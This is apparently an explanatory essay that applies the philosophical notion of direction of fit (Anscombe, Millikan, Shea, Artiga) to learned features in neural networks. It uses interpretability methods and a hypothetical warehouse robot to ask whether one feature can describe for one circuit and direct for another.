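# Whether one learned feature can describe for one circuit and direct for another

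## Direction of fit, features and the circuits that read them

Direction of fit is a term from the philosophy of mind and language for a difference between two kinds of representation. Beliefs and statements should match the world, whereas the world should come to match desires and commands. Philosophers developed the distinction for people and what they say, and applying it to the inside of an artificial neural network is newer. The question arises when someone finds a state in a network that varies with, say, danger. That state could be a record that danger is present, an instruction to avoid it, or possibly a record for one part of the network and an instruction for another.

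### Anscombe's list

The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. Suppose the shopping list has "butter" on it but the man has put margarine in his basket. The mistake is his, and he can't correct it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list. If the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in the detective's list, and he should cross out the word. Michael Thompson, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), describes the difference as one of repair, with the detective changing the list after a mismatch and the shopper changing the basket.

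Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, reduces the example to a single grocery list, which its owner can use either as a shopping list or as an inventory of what she has already bought. If the list and the bag differ, the bag is wrong in the first use and the list is wrong in the second. Millikan calls a representation *directive* when the world should conform to it and *descriptive* when it should conform to the world. Directive states therefore have world-to-mind fit, and descriptive states have mind-to-world fit. Using one list instead of two makes it easier to see that the direction of fit can change while the paper and ink stay the same, because only the owner's use of them has changed.

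It is easy to talk of fault with shoppers and detectives, because people can answer for their mistakes. Kissine (2007), in *Direction of Fit*, objects that such talk is still a metaphor. In his example, one person believes that it will rain tomorrow, another wants it to rain, and the day turns out dry. The world matches neither the belief nor the desire. Most of us would call the belief wrong and the desire merely unsatisfied, and the philosopher John Searle, who did most to spread the notion of direction of fit, points out that nobody fixes an unsatisfied desire by declaring it mistaken. Kissine accepts that rational people behave like this, but he objects that their behaviour helps only once we already know which state is the belief and which is the desire.

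Kissine's own remedy is based on causation. A perceptual belief is satisfied only if things are as the person takes them to be and the person's perceptual contact with the object caused the belief. An intention, by contrast, must cause what satisfies it. In Searle's example, if I intend to lift my arm and somebody hoists it with a rope and pulley, my arm has gone up but I haven't carried out my intention. A desire need not cause what satisfies it, so a wish for a glass of water is satisfied whoever brings the water.

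The complaint about metaphor is more serious for neural networks, because a network contains nobody who, like the shopper, feels obliged to correct the basket. An account that covers networks has to explain why one side is at fault when the two don't match, without relying on anybody's sense of having made a mistake. Millikan looks for the explanation in biological function, and the philosopher Nicholas Shea looks for it in outcomes that evolution or learning has stabilised.

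### Vehicle, content and attitude

A shopping list is made of ink on paper and represents things to buy, such as butter. Martínez (2025), in the encyclopedia entry *Mental Representation*, distinguishes the *vehicle* of a representation from its *content*. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries the representation, such as a neuron or a pattern of activity across many neurons. The content is what the item represents. When the content has the form of a whole claim, such as that it is raining here now, we can specify it by stating the condition under which the claim is true (or, for a command, the condition under which somebody has fulfilled it).

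Not all content has that form. The concept *dog* has content, since it is about dogs, but "dog" on its own is neither true nor false, and no one can obey it. Researchers tend to label the features they find in networks with single words, such as "coffee" or "Paris", and these labels have no direction of fit. To ask about a feature's direction of fit, we have to treat its activity at some point in a text as standing for a condition, for example that the passage is about coffee, or that the next sentence is to be about coffee. The label "coffee" suits both conditions, so it is easy to overlook that we have chosen between them.

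Attitude is also distinct from content. I can believe that there is butter in the basket, want there to be, or fear that there is, and the content is the same each time. On this usual picture, direction of fit belongs to the attitude, and the content is neutral between attitudes. Millikan rejects the idea that content comes first and attitude is added to it. She holds that "content is an aspect of attitude", meaning that we abstract content from the whole job a representation does for whatever uses it. She concludes that one representation can carry two different contents at once, each relative to a different attitude. She calls a state that both describes and directs a pushmi-pullyu representation.

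If use matters this much, a representation needs something that uses it. Martínez gives the example of tree rings. A botanist can count them to find out how old the tree was, but nothing in the tree reads them, so it is awkward to call them the tree's representations of its age. Many theorists conclude that a representation needs a producer, the mechanism that puts the state in place, and a consumer, the mechanism that takes the state as input and uses it to do its own job. From here on, this report calls the consumer a "reader", which is closer to how people who study neural networks talk.

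### How a network stores a feature

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and the activity of the units, or "neurons", at each layer is a list of numbers called the activation vector *x*. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. Researchers therefore turned to representing features as directions instead of individual neurons. A direction is a vector *v* with as many entries as *x*, and it normally draws on many neurons at once. If *v* has length 1, the strength of the feature in a given activation vector is the dot product *a* = *v*·*x*, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results.

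Here, a *feature* is such a direction, or sometimes a single unit, that varies with something interpretable and that later computation can use. Sharkey and colleagues note that the term still lacks a satisfying formal definition, even though the most popular methods aim to find features. These methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts as directions, combine concepts by adding their directions, and encode a concept's intensity by how far the activation vector extends along its direction. Evidence supports the hypothesis for some concepts, but in at least some models it does not hold for all of them.

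A later component gets at the feature by taking a weighted sum. The component has its own vector of weights, *w*, and its first step is to compute *w*·*x*. Write *x* as *x*₀ + *av*, where *x*₀ is everything in the activation vector that lies at right angles to the feature. Then

*w*·*x* = *w*·*x*₀ + *a*(*w*·*v*).

The feature affects the component only through the last term, which multiplies the feature's strength *a* by *w*·*v*. Suppose that *w*·*v* is 0.8 for one component and −0.5 for another. The same feature at strength 2 then adds 1.6 to the first component's sum and subtracts 1 from the second's. If *w*·*v* is zero, the feature doesn't change the component's sum. The sum's later effect depends on the rest of the *circuit*, the set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

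### One stream, many readers

In a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, this sharing is built into the design. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from the stream by a linear projection, which is a batch of weighted sums, and writes by adding its result back in. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and the output of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues think of it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own.

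If layer 5 writes a feature into the stream, every later layer can read it, because what a layer adds stays there until another layer deletes it. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the remaining layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one, and each of those neurons takes its own weighted sum of the stream. Attention heads, which move information from one token to another, also read the stream. Each head has separate input weights for determining which tokens to draw on and what to copy from them. One feature can enter the same head through both sets of weights and so affect both.

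For a feature to have exactly one reader, every other downstream weight vector would have to be at right angles to it, which would be a strange coincidence in a trained network. Most of the overlaps may well be too small to count as reading, but a feature should normally have several substantial ones. Training can also make reading more selective. An attention head works with a small subspace of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so layers can communicate through subspaces that other layers leave alone. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that earlier layers write features into small subspaces that later layers read out.

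A feature may not stay available for as long as the stream's additive design suggests. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* describes a single feature-finding tool trained on every layer of the stream at once. The researchers expected features to switch on at some layer and stay active in the layers above, but found that many were active at only one layer for a given token. Two circuits in distant layers may therefore be reading different features, even if a researcher has given both the same name.

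Reading a feature, by computing *w*·*x*, is only the first step of what a component does. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that starting with a weighted sum doesn't make a function linear, because non-linear steps follow inside the layer and the network also rescales the vector. If we add something to the stream at one layer, we can't work out its effects several layers later by simple arithmetic. The formula above shows how a feature enters a circuit but not what the circuit does with it, and direction of fit may depend on what the circuit does.

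### Finding a feature and testing what it does

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the activation vector. Researchers run the network on labelled texts, for instance true and false ones, and fit the weights that best separate the two groups. Those weights give a candidate direction. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that anything downstream reads it, so the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts probes as clues that still need a causal test.

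A *sparse autoencoder* is a small separate network that learns to reconstruct activation vectors and needs no labels in advance. Its middle layer is very wide, but only a few units in it may be active at a time. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) notes that the older kind of autoencoder has a narrow middle layer instead. The sparse autoencoder's layer is wide because networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called *superposition* and can work as long as few features are active together. Each unit of the middle layer, called a *latent*, has its own direction in the original network, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it. The reconstruction loses a good deal of information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which researchers inserted an autoencoder with 16 million latents into OpenAI's GPT-4, and the model then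 predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation.

Researchers test what a feature does by changing it and watching the output. *Ablation* removes the feature. If its direction *v* has length 1, they replace *x* with *x* − (*v*·*x*)*v*, which sets the feature's strength to zero and changes nothing at right angles to *v*. If a behaviour then disappears, it depended on the feature, at least under that edit. *Steering* adds a multiple of the direction, replacing *x* with *x* + α*v*, where the researcher chooses α. If the behaviour then appears, the feature can cause it.

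A feature that can direct behaviour when amplified may not do so at its ordinary values. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) re-examined a latent that Ferrando and colleagues published in 2025. It comes from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, and tends to be active on names about which the model gets every question wrong. When the earlier team added the latent's direction at roughly twice the length of the stream vector, the model declined to answer almost every question about such names. Che and Li reproduced this strong steering effect, but when they set the latent to values it takes on ordinary inputs, the model's willingness to answer hardly changed. They conclude that even if a feature tracks a concept and steers behaviour, this does not show that the model uses it. They ask for tests at natural values, such as copying the feature's value from one prompt into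 a matched one. How well a feature tracks a concept is also a poor guide to how well it steers. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which set AI agents to search for features, reports that several agents found features that separated texts almost perfectly, but very few of these reliably steered the model's output.

Evidence that a feature tracks or steers something does not establish whether the feature is descriptive or directive. A belief that it is raining steers a person to take an umbrella, and would do so even if we implanted it on a dry day, but it is still descriptive. Thirst tracks how dry the body is, but it is clearly directive. The latent in Gemma could be a record that the name is unfamiliar, which other parts of the model use to determine whether to answer, or it could be an instruction not to answer. Probes, ablation and steering, taken alone, would give much the same results either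 way.

But suppose one circuit reads such a feature to report whether a name is familiar, and another reads it to hold back an answer. The first circuit works properly only if the feature matches the facts about the name. Suppose the second circuit's job is to make the output match the feature. Can the feature then have a different direction of fit for each circuit, and if so, is the feature a goal?

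## The argument that use fixes the direction of fit

The argument that one feature can describe for one circuit and direct for another has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Direction of fit is a matter of which side is at fault when a state and the world do not match.
2. Which side is at fault depends on the job that a reader does with the state.
3. Two readers of one state can have different jobs.
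4. What the two readers read is one vehicle.
5. So one vehicle can be descriptive for one reader and directive for the other.

Premise 3 is easy to grant, although the jobs must differ in that one circuit's job is to bring about some condition, while the other circuit relies on that condition holding. Two circuits that both rely on it could have quite different jobs and the same direction of fit. Premise 4 is an empirical claim about the network being studied. Most of the philosophical dispute concerns premises 1 and 2, because someone who rejects either can accept any experimental finding about the two circuits and still deny the conclusion.

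### Why the definition starts from failure

Premise 1 comes from Anscombe's two lists. Later philosophers kept the idea but changed the wording. Searle suggested that "responsibility for fitting" might be a better phrase than "direction of fit".

*Against representations with two directions of fit* (2014) explains why the definition has to mention failure. A belief that it is raining and a desire for rain both succeed when it rains. The difference between them shows only when the state and the world don't match, because then there is a right way and a wrong way to restore the match, as there was for Anscombe's shopper and detective.

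The same paper distinguishes two readings of direction of fit. The normative reading concerns which side *ought* to change, while the dispositional reading, which the philosopher Michael Smith proposed, concerns which side *tends* to change. Smith holds that a belief that *p* tends to disappear when the person has a perception that not-*p*, while a desire that *p* tends to persist and to dispose the person to bring *p* about.

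The dispositional reading applies poorly to many features in neural networks. A network often computes a feature only once, so the feature can neither disappear nor persist when contrary evidence arrives. The argument therefore needs the normative reading, and premise 2 has to supply the "ought".

### Millikan's definitions

Millikan gets the "ought" from biological function. The *proper function* of a type of thing is, roughly, what it has been doing that accounts for its continued reproduction. Something can have a proper function and usually fail to perform it. The eyeblink reflex, for example, has the function of protecting the eye, even though most of the blinks it triggers keep nothing out.

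On her definition, a representation is directive if part of its job is to get its readers to bring about the condition that would satisfy it. She compares it to a blueprint. Desires are directive because the systems that make and use them survived because desires sometimes led to their own fulfilment. This holds even though perhaps most desires go unsatisfied and some, such as the desire to square the circle, can't be satisfied.

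On her account, a representation is descriptive when a certain condition must hold for its reader, guided by it in the proper way, to do the reader's own job as designed. That condition is the representation's truth condition. She does not define a descriptive representation as one whose function is to match the world. Her example is a belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet. The umbrella has to be there if the belief is to help me keep off the rain. It also has to be there if I use the belief to work out whether Susan returned my umbrella and am to get the right answer by more than luck.

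*Teleosemantics*, a chapter on theories of this kind, applies the idea to monkeys' alarm calls. The monkeys run into the trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up when they hear an eagle alarm, and look down when they hear a snake alarm. The truth condition of each call is the circumstance in which that response would help the hearer survive. So the hearer's behaviour determines what the call represents.

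Both of Millikan's definitions support premise 2, because both refer to the reader's job. If that job is to produce the condition and the condition doesn't come about, something went wrong in producing it, but if the job only presupposes the condition and the condition doesn't hold, the state has misled the reader.

The definitions also explain why Millikan treats content as an aspect of attitude and allows one representation to have two contents. She derives a representation's satisfaction condition from its function, so a representation with two functions can have two satisfaction conditions. She puts this in terms of attitudes, not readers, but she comes close to the two-reader case in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*. There she describes content as "radically context dependent" and writes that, on her theory, nobody would suppose that the same "shape" has to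 represent the same thing when another part of the system uses it for another purpose.

### Shea's definitions

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, draws a similar distinction without dividing the system into producers and readers. He begins with *task functions*, which are outcomes that a system produces robustly and that natural selection, learning or the organism's own persistence has stabilised. He then asks which of the system's internal states help to explain how it achieves those outcomes. A state *R* carries correlational information about a condition *C* if *R*'s presence changes the probability of *C*. This correlation contributes to content only if it is part of an *unmediated* explanation of the system's success, which roughly means that the explanation does not rely instead on *R*'s correlation with some other condition.

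It is tempting to say that states caused by inputs are descriptive and states that cause outputs are directive. Shea agrees that this is often how things turn out. An estimate of how many objects are in view depends on input and is descriptive, while a motor program causes movement and is directive. But he doesn't want to define the difference by causes. Cells in a frog's eye could represent the location of flies even if what made them fire were patches of light that attract flies, in which case the flies would arrive after the firing and could not have caused it. What matters to Shea is how *C* enters the explanation. He gives two definitions, which in slightly simplified form are:

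- *R* has the directive content *produce C* if *R*'s producing *C* is part of an unmediated explanation of how the system performs its task functions.
- *R* has the descriptive content *C obtains* if *C*'s obtaining when *R* is present is part of such an explanation, by a route that does not go via *R*'s producing *C*.

Without the last clause, every effective instruction would also count as a description of its own result. Suppose a state with the content *get sugar* leads an animal to sugar. The state then correlates with the animal's getting sugar, and the sugar helps explain why learning kept the state.

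However, the clause should sometimes allow a state to describe something that it causes. To test for this, Shea asks whether the explanation would work just as well if *R* had only detected some other sign of *C* and had played no part in producing *C*. He applies this test to corollary discharge, in which other parts of the nervous system use a copy of a motor command to prepare for the movement.

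Some theorists measure direction of fit by how strongly a state correlates with the world and with behaviour. Shea discusses Kevin Zollman's proposal that a signal has only one direction of fit if it carries more information about the state of the world than about the receiver's acts, or the reverse. This measure gives each signal a single overall balance, which would be hard to use for a feature with two readers because it doesn't show which reader depends on which correlation. Shea similarly objects that such measures miss the extra descriptive content that a motor program acquires when another system relies on it.

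Shea also describes a case in which one vehicle changes its direction of fit as its role changes. Rats have *place cells*, which fire when the animal is at a particular location. Suppose a rat has worked out a route, and the cell for the next location becomes active as a target. The rat then moves so as to reduce the difference between the activity of this cell and that of the cell for its present location. In this role, the target cell has the content *move to location y*. When the rat gets there and sensory input activates the same cell, its content is *I am at location y*. Shea offers this only as an illustration, and the cell has its two roles at different times, whereas the five-step argument is about two roles at once.

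### A robot bound for bay 7

A hypothetical warehouse robot runs on a small neural network. When an order comes in for bay 7, a planning circuit sets a feature that marks that bay. A steering circuit reads the feature and drives the robot there. A scheduling circuit reads the same feature and reserves the bay's loading dock. During training, the steering circuit got credit when the robot reached the bay on the order, and the scheduling circuit got credit when the robot was there to use the dock.

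The robot reaches the marked bay in 90 of 100 runs. A reservation pays +1 if the robot is there and −1 if it isn't, so the scheduler's mean gain per run is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

If *p* is the probability that the robot reaches the marked bay, the mean gain is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. This is 0 when *p* is 50%, and if *p* is lower, the scheduler would do better never to reserve anything. The match between the feature and the robot's location therefore explains why training kept the scheduler's tendency to reserve docks.

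In one sense, the explanation does depend on the feature's causing the robot to arrive. If we cut the link between the feature and the steering circuit, the robot will seldom reach the marked bay, and the scheduler's gain will fall too. But this only shows where the feature's reliability comes from.

To test whether the source affects the scheduler's performance, we can disconnect the scheduler from the feature and give it an outside report. Suppose a human dispatcher watches the aisles, predicts the robot's destination early enough to reserve a dock, and is right 90 times in 100. The scheduler's mean gain is still 0.8, even though the dispatcher has no influence over the wheels. The scheduler passes Shea's test, so for the scheduler the feature has the descriptive content *the robot will be at bay 7*.

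The dispatcher's prediction would be no use to the steering circuit, because the circuit would have nothing to contribute if its input merely predicted arrivals that something else caused. The circuit succeeds because marking bay 7 sends the robot to bay 7. Shea remarks that a directive state has no point if its condition already holds. A robot already at bay 7 doesn't need steering there, though it may still need a dock.

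If the robot stops at bay 5 while the feature still marks bay 7, then for the steering circuit the error is in the driving. A wheel may have slipped, or the circuit may have taken a wrong turn, and the robot should drive on to bay 7. Changing the feature to bay 5 would make it match the robot's position but leave the order undelivered.

The scheduler lost a point because the feature marked the wrong bay. If the feature had marked bay 5, the scheduler would have reserved the dock there and gained a point. Moving the robot to bay 7 in time would also have saved the reservation, but the fault lies with the feature because moving the robot isn't part of the scheduler's job. The scheduler can do its job wherever the robot ends up, as long as the feature marks the right bay.

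The feature also has to be more reliable for the scheduler than for the steering circuit. If a wasted reservation lost 3 points, the scheduler would gain only 0.6 points per run at 90% reliability and would break even at 75%. The steering circuit has no such threshold. A feature that got the robot to the right bay three times in ten might be worth keeping if nothing else did better, much as the eyeblink reflex is worth having even though many blinks are wasted.

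The feature may also direct the scheduler, since it causes a reservation. But the reservation is a different condition from the arrival, and the arrival is the only condition that the steering circuit must produce and the scheduler must rely on. The philosopher Marc Artiga argues that on Millikan's account every representation turns out to be directive, because each must prompt its reader to do something from some range of behaviours. Shea replies that when the range is very wide, "do one of these many things" explains too little to count as content. That reply does little to rule out a directive reading here, because the scheduler does one narrow thing with the feature.

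### Producers

Millikan and Shea both hold teleological theories, which explain content by functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes these as the functions of the systems that "produce or use" the representation, and philosophers disagree about whether production or use matters. Karen Neander and Fred Dretske put more weight on production. Neander holds that a sensory state represents whatever the mechanism that produces it has the function of responding to, while Dretske holds that a state represents what it has the function of indicating.

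If a feature's producer alone fixed its direction of fit, premise 2 would be false. The robot's feature has one producer, the planning circuit, whose job is to choose destinations. That would make the feature an instruction, whatever else read it. The scheduler would be like a spy who learns where an army will be tomorrow by reading its orders, which doesn't turn the orders into reports.

The comparison works because the spy had no influence on how the army writes its orders. But readers often influence producers. On the usual teleological view, as Shea explains it, a producer has the function of making *R* when *C* obtains only if *C*'s obtaining helped to explain the reader's success. Dretske also gives use a role, since he thinks an internal indicator acquires its function when learning recruits it to cause a movement. If engineers train the robot's whole network together, scheduling errors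 will also adjust the planning circuit, and may lead it to avoid marking bays that the robot rarely reaches. The planner then has two functions, so even a theory based only on producers could allow the feature two directions of fit.

The objection is harder to answer if the engineers add the scheduler later and leave the planner as it was. A defender of the producer-based view can then consistently hold that the feature is purely directive and that the scheduler exploits it. Millikan's definition gives a different answer, because the scheduler's own training made it depend on the match. Her answer is more useful for explaining why the scheduler succeeds or fails, and the producer-based answer for explaining why the feature exists. The five-step argument is therefore stronger when both readers have shaped the feature.

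### Content without use

Robert Cummins (1996) argues, in *More about Error* and the chapter after it, that a theory of content must abandon every form of the doctrine that meaning is use. In his terminology, to use a representation is to apply it to a target, such as the current position in a chess game. On his account, the representation has its own content, which depends on its structure, and an error occurs when that content doesn't fit the target. Cummins thinks a use theory undermines the notion of error because it identifies the content with the target in cases of correct use.

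He particularly wants to distinguish accuracy from effectiveness. Mistaking a hawk for a crow is more serious for a field mouse than mistaking a crow for a hawk. Crows are much more common than hawks, so a fast system that sounds many false alarms may be less accurate than a slow one and still serve the mouse better. According to *The scientific use of 'representation' and 'function'* (2008), his complaint is that use theories make explanations vacuous. If an accurate representation is just one that leads to success, we explain nothing by saying that an animal succeeded because it represented the world accurately.

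Millikan's account leaves more room for the distinction than this suggests. Suppose our robot stops at bay 5, but another robot turns up at bay 7, uses the reserved dock and earns the scheduler its point. The feature was effective but still wrong, because Millikan ties truth to success that comes about by design, and this success was a fluke. Explaining the scheduler's usual success by the feature's reliability is also informative, because we can count how often the robot reaches the marked bay without checking whether any reservation earned a point.

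The case is harder for a use theorist if bays 7 and 8 share a dock, because the scheduler then works just as well when the robot stops at bay 8, every time and by design. The use theorist would probably have to conclude that for the scheduler the feature means *the robot will be at bay 7 or 8*, and so would find no error when the robot stops at bay 8, though Cummins still could.

The argument requires only that use fix direction of fit, not content, and Cummins's view allows this. He observes that a representation with the content that I am rich can be part of a rational desire and also of an irrational belief. As Millikan describes Cummins's theory, applying a representation to a target first gives a semantic content, and its role in thought then makes it a belief, a desire or something else. On this view, the robot's feature could have one content and two roles, which is, if anything, a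 simpler version of the two-reader case. Cummins would reject Millikan's further claim that the two roles can also give the feature two contents.

Cummins holds that a representation is isomorphic to what it represents, meaning that its parts and their relations can be paired off with those of the thing represented. In reply, Millikan points out that almost any structure is isomorphic to almost anything under some pairing rule, so Cummins has to explain why one rule is the right one. She thinks the answer lies in how the reader is designed to read the structure. Suppose that an activation of 0.7 marks bay 7 because the circuits convert 0.7 into that bay. Under a rule that numbered the bays from the other end of the aisle, 0.7 would mark a different bay.

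A related difficulty comes from *Representation and unexploited content*, which argues that a representation can have content that the system can't currently exploit, and that teleological theories can't allow for this. The robot might have an internal map whose layout preserves the distances between bays, although no circuit uses those distances yet. The map may represent them. But until a circuit relies on the distances or works to bring them about, a mismatch between the map and the bays doesn't put either at fault. So even if the map has this content before any circuit uses it, the content doesn't yet have a direction of fit.

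### Giving up direction of fit

Other critics think direction of fit isn't worth defining. John Milliken's *In a Fitter Direction* (2008) argues for abandoning the metaphor because it oversimplifies the roles of belief and desire and leads us to look for a single fundamental contrast that we are unlikely to find.

Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, argue in more detail, mainly against Smith's dispositional account. Smith needs a perception that not-*p* to end a belief that *p* but not a desire that *p*. If the perception involves believing that not-*p*, Smith is using the notion of belief to explain what belief is. If the perception is only an appearance, it often fails to end the belief. An experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Desires can also fail to persist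 as the account requires. Sobel and Copp describe a fan who wants the San Francisco 49ers to win, but stops wanting it as soon as they begin to lose.

They don't think the normative reading fares better. On this reading, people ought to believe that *p* only if *p*, but may properly desire *p* even when it is false. This presupposes that beliefs can be true whereas desires can only be satisfied, which is the difference that direction of fit was meant to explain. They also think the normative reading has the order of explanation backwards. A state is subject to the norms of belief because it is a belief, so beliefs and desires must already differ in some non-normative way. The dispute is not over, and Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, defends a normative account after raising objections to two earlier analyses.

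The objection to Smith doesn't apply to the robot. Neither Millikan nor Shea requires a feature to disappear when a sensor detects bay 5. The feature can stay unchanged and still be wrong for the scheduler. Shea's definitions also distinguish producing a condition from depending on its holding for some other reason, so they don't have to assume a difference between truth and satisfaction.

Sobel and Copp's demand for a non-normative difference counts in favour of premise 2. Training rewarded the steering circuit for bringing the robot to bay 7 and the scheduler for reserving a dock where the robot would be. These facts about training are non-normative, and they explain why we locate the fault in the driving for the steering circuit and in the feature for the scheduler. "Fault" here means only that something failed to do what selection or learning had kept it for, whether or not anyone feels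 obliged to correct it.

The critics may still be correct that direction of fit can't tell us what beliefs and desires are. Sobel and Copp leave open whether a functionalist theory, which defines mental states by what they do, could succeed. They expect such a theory to appeal to several differences between beliefs and desires, including their roles in inference. The steering circuit's use of the feature shares one characteristic with desire, which isn't enough to establish that the robot wants to be at bay 7.

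## Two directions for one reader and two directions for two readers

The warehouse robot's feature gets its two directions of fit from two circuits that read it. In Millikan's best-known examples of pushmi-pullyu representations, a single reader supplies both directions. The robot's feature resembles these examples, but some objections to pushmi-pullyu representations don't apply to it.

### The hen's call and the bee's dance

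When a hen finds food, she makes a call that brings her chicks running. Millikan assumes, for simplicity, that natural selection kept the call only because it has this effect. The call then has the directive content *come here now and eat*. But running to the hen helps a chick only if there is food beside her, so the call also has the descriptive content *there is food here now*. These contents are different conditions, since a chick can bring about its own arrival but not the presence of food.

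A honeybee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances in a figure of eight. The direction and distance the other bees then fly depend on the dance, so the dance both describes where the nectar is and directs them there. Millikan mentions evidence that the dance first causes a bee to mark the nectar on an inner map. If the bee uses the mark only to fly to the nectar, she counts the mark as a pushmi-pullyu representation too. But she adds in a note that bees do not follow a dance that places the nectar where they have found a large body of water. Those bees seem to check the dance against what they already know, so their response is less direct than a chick's.

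Millikan insists that a pushmi-pullyu representation isn't just a description and an instruction joined together. If it were, a chick could use one half without the other. For instance, it could note that there is food near the hen and come back for it after a nap. Millikan thinks it reasonable to assume that chicks don't work like this, and that a chick runs to the hen when it hears her call, without first reasoning from a belief about the food and a desire to eat.

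Philosophers call the step from a belief and a desire to an action *practical inference*. Millikan argues that purely descriptive and purely directive states are useless without it. An animal with only such states has to combine knowing where the food is with wanting it before it will go there. She therefore considers pushmi-pullyu states more primitive than beliefs and desires, and expects that they evolved earlier. Practical inference takes extra machinery, but it lets an animal store facts it has no immediate use for and keep goals it doesn't yet know how to reach. It may also reduce the number of states the animal needs. If five kinds of fact each bear on four needs, an animal that can combine facts with needs requires nine states, whereas one with a separate pushmi-pullyu state for every pairing requires twenty.

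### One notice and two groups of readers

One of Millikan's examples from human language is closer to the robot. A university catalogue states that professors will hold office hours every day during registration week. She classes the sentence as pushmi-pullyu because it informs both students and professors and also gives the professors an intention to hold the hours. It doesn't instruct the students to do anything. Suppose a professor stays at home on Tuesday. From the university's point of view, nothing was wrong with the notice and the professor should have come in. But a student who went to the office that day had relied on a notice that was false. The professor was responsible for bringing about the same condition that the student's plans depended on, which was that the professor would be in the office on Tuesday.

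We can distinguish the robot's feature from the hen's call by asking what would have happened with fewer readers. If chicks had never responded to the call, it would have had neither content, because both contents depend on what chicks do when they hear it. The robot's feature has two readers, so it could have either direction of fit without the other. If the engineers had never built the scheduler, the feature would still direct the steering circuit to bay 7, but no circuit would depend on the robot's being there. If a human driver had always steered from a printed order, the scheduler could still use the feature to predict where the robot would be, but the feature would not direct the robot anywhere.

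### Artiga's argument that every representation is double

Millikan wants her theory to allow for pure descriptions and pure directives as well as pushmi-pullyu states. Artiga (2014), in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that it can't. He means the argument to apply to any theory that explains content by the functions of a producer and a reader.

1. A state is a representation only if it stands between a producer and a reader. The reader's function is to produce some effect *E*, and the producer's function is to help the reader by making the state when some condition *S* holds.
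2. The simplest explanation of how the reader has performed its function in the past has to mention *S*.
3. By Millikan's definition of descriptive content, the state therefore describes *S*.
4. A producer can help a reader only by helping it to do its job, so the state is supposed to make the reader produce *E*.
5. If a state is supposed to make its reader produce *E*, it directs the reader to produce *E*.
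6. So every representation describes one thing and directs another.

Artiga illustrates the theory with beavers. A beaver that notices danger slaps the water with its tail, and the other beavers hide. Hiding was worth the time and energy only when there was danger, so the slap describes danger. The slap is also supposed to make the beavers hide, so it directs them to hide.

Each step follows from what the theory takes a representation to be, so the conclusion is that all representations *must* be double, not just that they happen to be. This is hard to accept for an order such as "Close the door!", which seems purely directive. It also undermines a reason for believing in pushmi-pullyu states. Their supporters hoped to explain pure directives as descendants of double states whose two sides evolution had separated, but if Artiga is correct, nothing could have separated them. He leaves open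 whether Millikan's followers should give up pushmi-pullyu representations or revise their theory of content.

### What the argument does to the two-reader case

By Artiga's reasoning, the robot's feature directs the steering circuit to bay 7 and also describes the order to it, since driving there is useful only if the order is for bay 7. The feature both describes the robot's future location to the scheduler and directs the scheduler to reserve the dock. It therefore has both directions of fit for each circuit, and it would be wrong to call it purely directive for one and purely descriptive for the other.

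Even if Artiga's argument fails, Millikan's own view seems to have this result. Each circuit responds to the feature directly, much as a chick responds to the call, without anything like practical inference, so she would presumably call the feature a pushmi-pullyu representation for each of them. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory similarly argues that *word embeddings*, the lists of numbers that some algorithms learn for words, are pushmi-pullyu representations, and that they describe the contexts in which words appear. But he distinguishes the content of an embedding from the contents of its features, so his conclusion about the whole list doesn't settle what any one feature in it describes or directs.

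But there is still a difference between the robot's two circuits, which shows up when we list the conditions separately.

| Circuit | Condition it relies on | Condition it should bring about |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | The order is for bay 7 | The robot is at bay 7 |
| Scheduling | The robot will be at bay 7 | The dock at bay 7 is unavailable to others |

The robot's arrival at bay 7 is in the right-hand column for the steering circuit and in the middle column for the scheduler. Artiga's argument doesn't change this, because it shows only that each reader has some condition to rely on and some effect to produce, not that one condition has both roles for the same reader. The five-step argument's conclusion therefore needs to mention the condition as well as the reader. The feature is directive *about the robot's arrival* for the steering circuit and descriptive about it for the scheduler.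 This is weaker than the claim that the feature has only one direction of fit for each circuit, but the comparison between driving errors and scheduling errors supports nothing stronger.

A more damaging response to Artiga's argument would be to adopt what he calls the Simple Account, which he contrasts with the pushmi-pullyu view. On this account, simple signals have only descriptive content, so the robot's feature would describe the order to the steering circuit and the arrival to the scheduler, and direct neither circuit. But Artiga accepts that orders and desires are directive. Anyone who holds the Simple Account therefore still has to explain how anything comes to be directive, and restricting simple signals to descriptive content doesn't help with that.

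### Replies to Artiga

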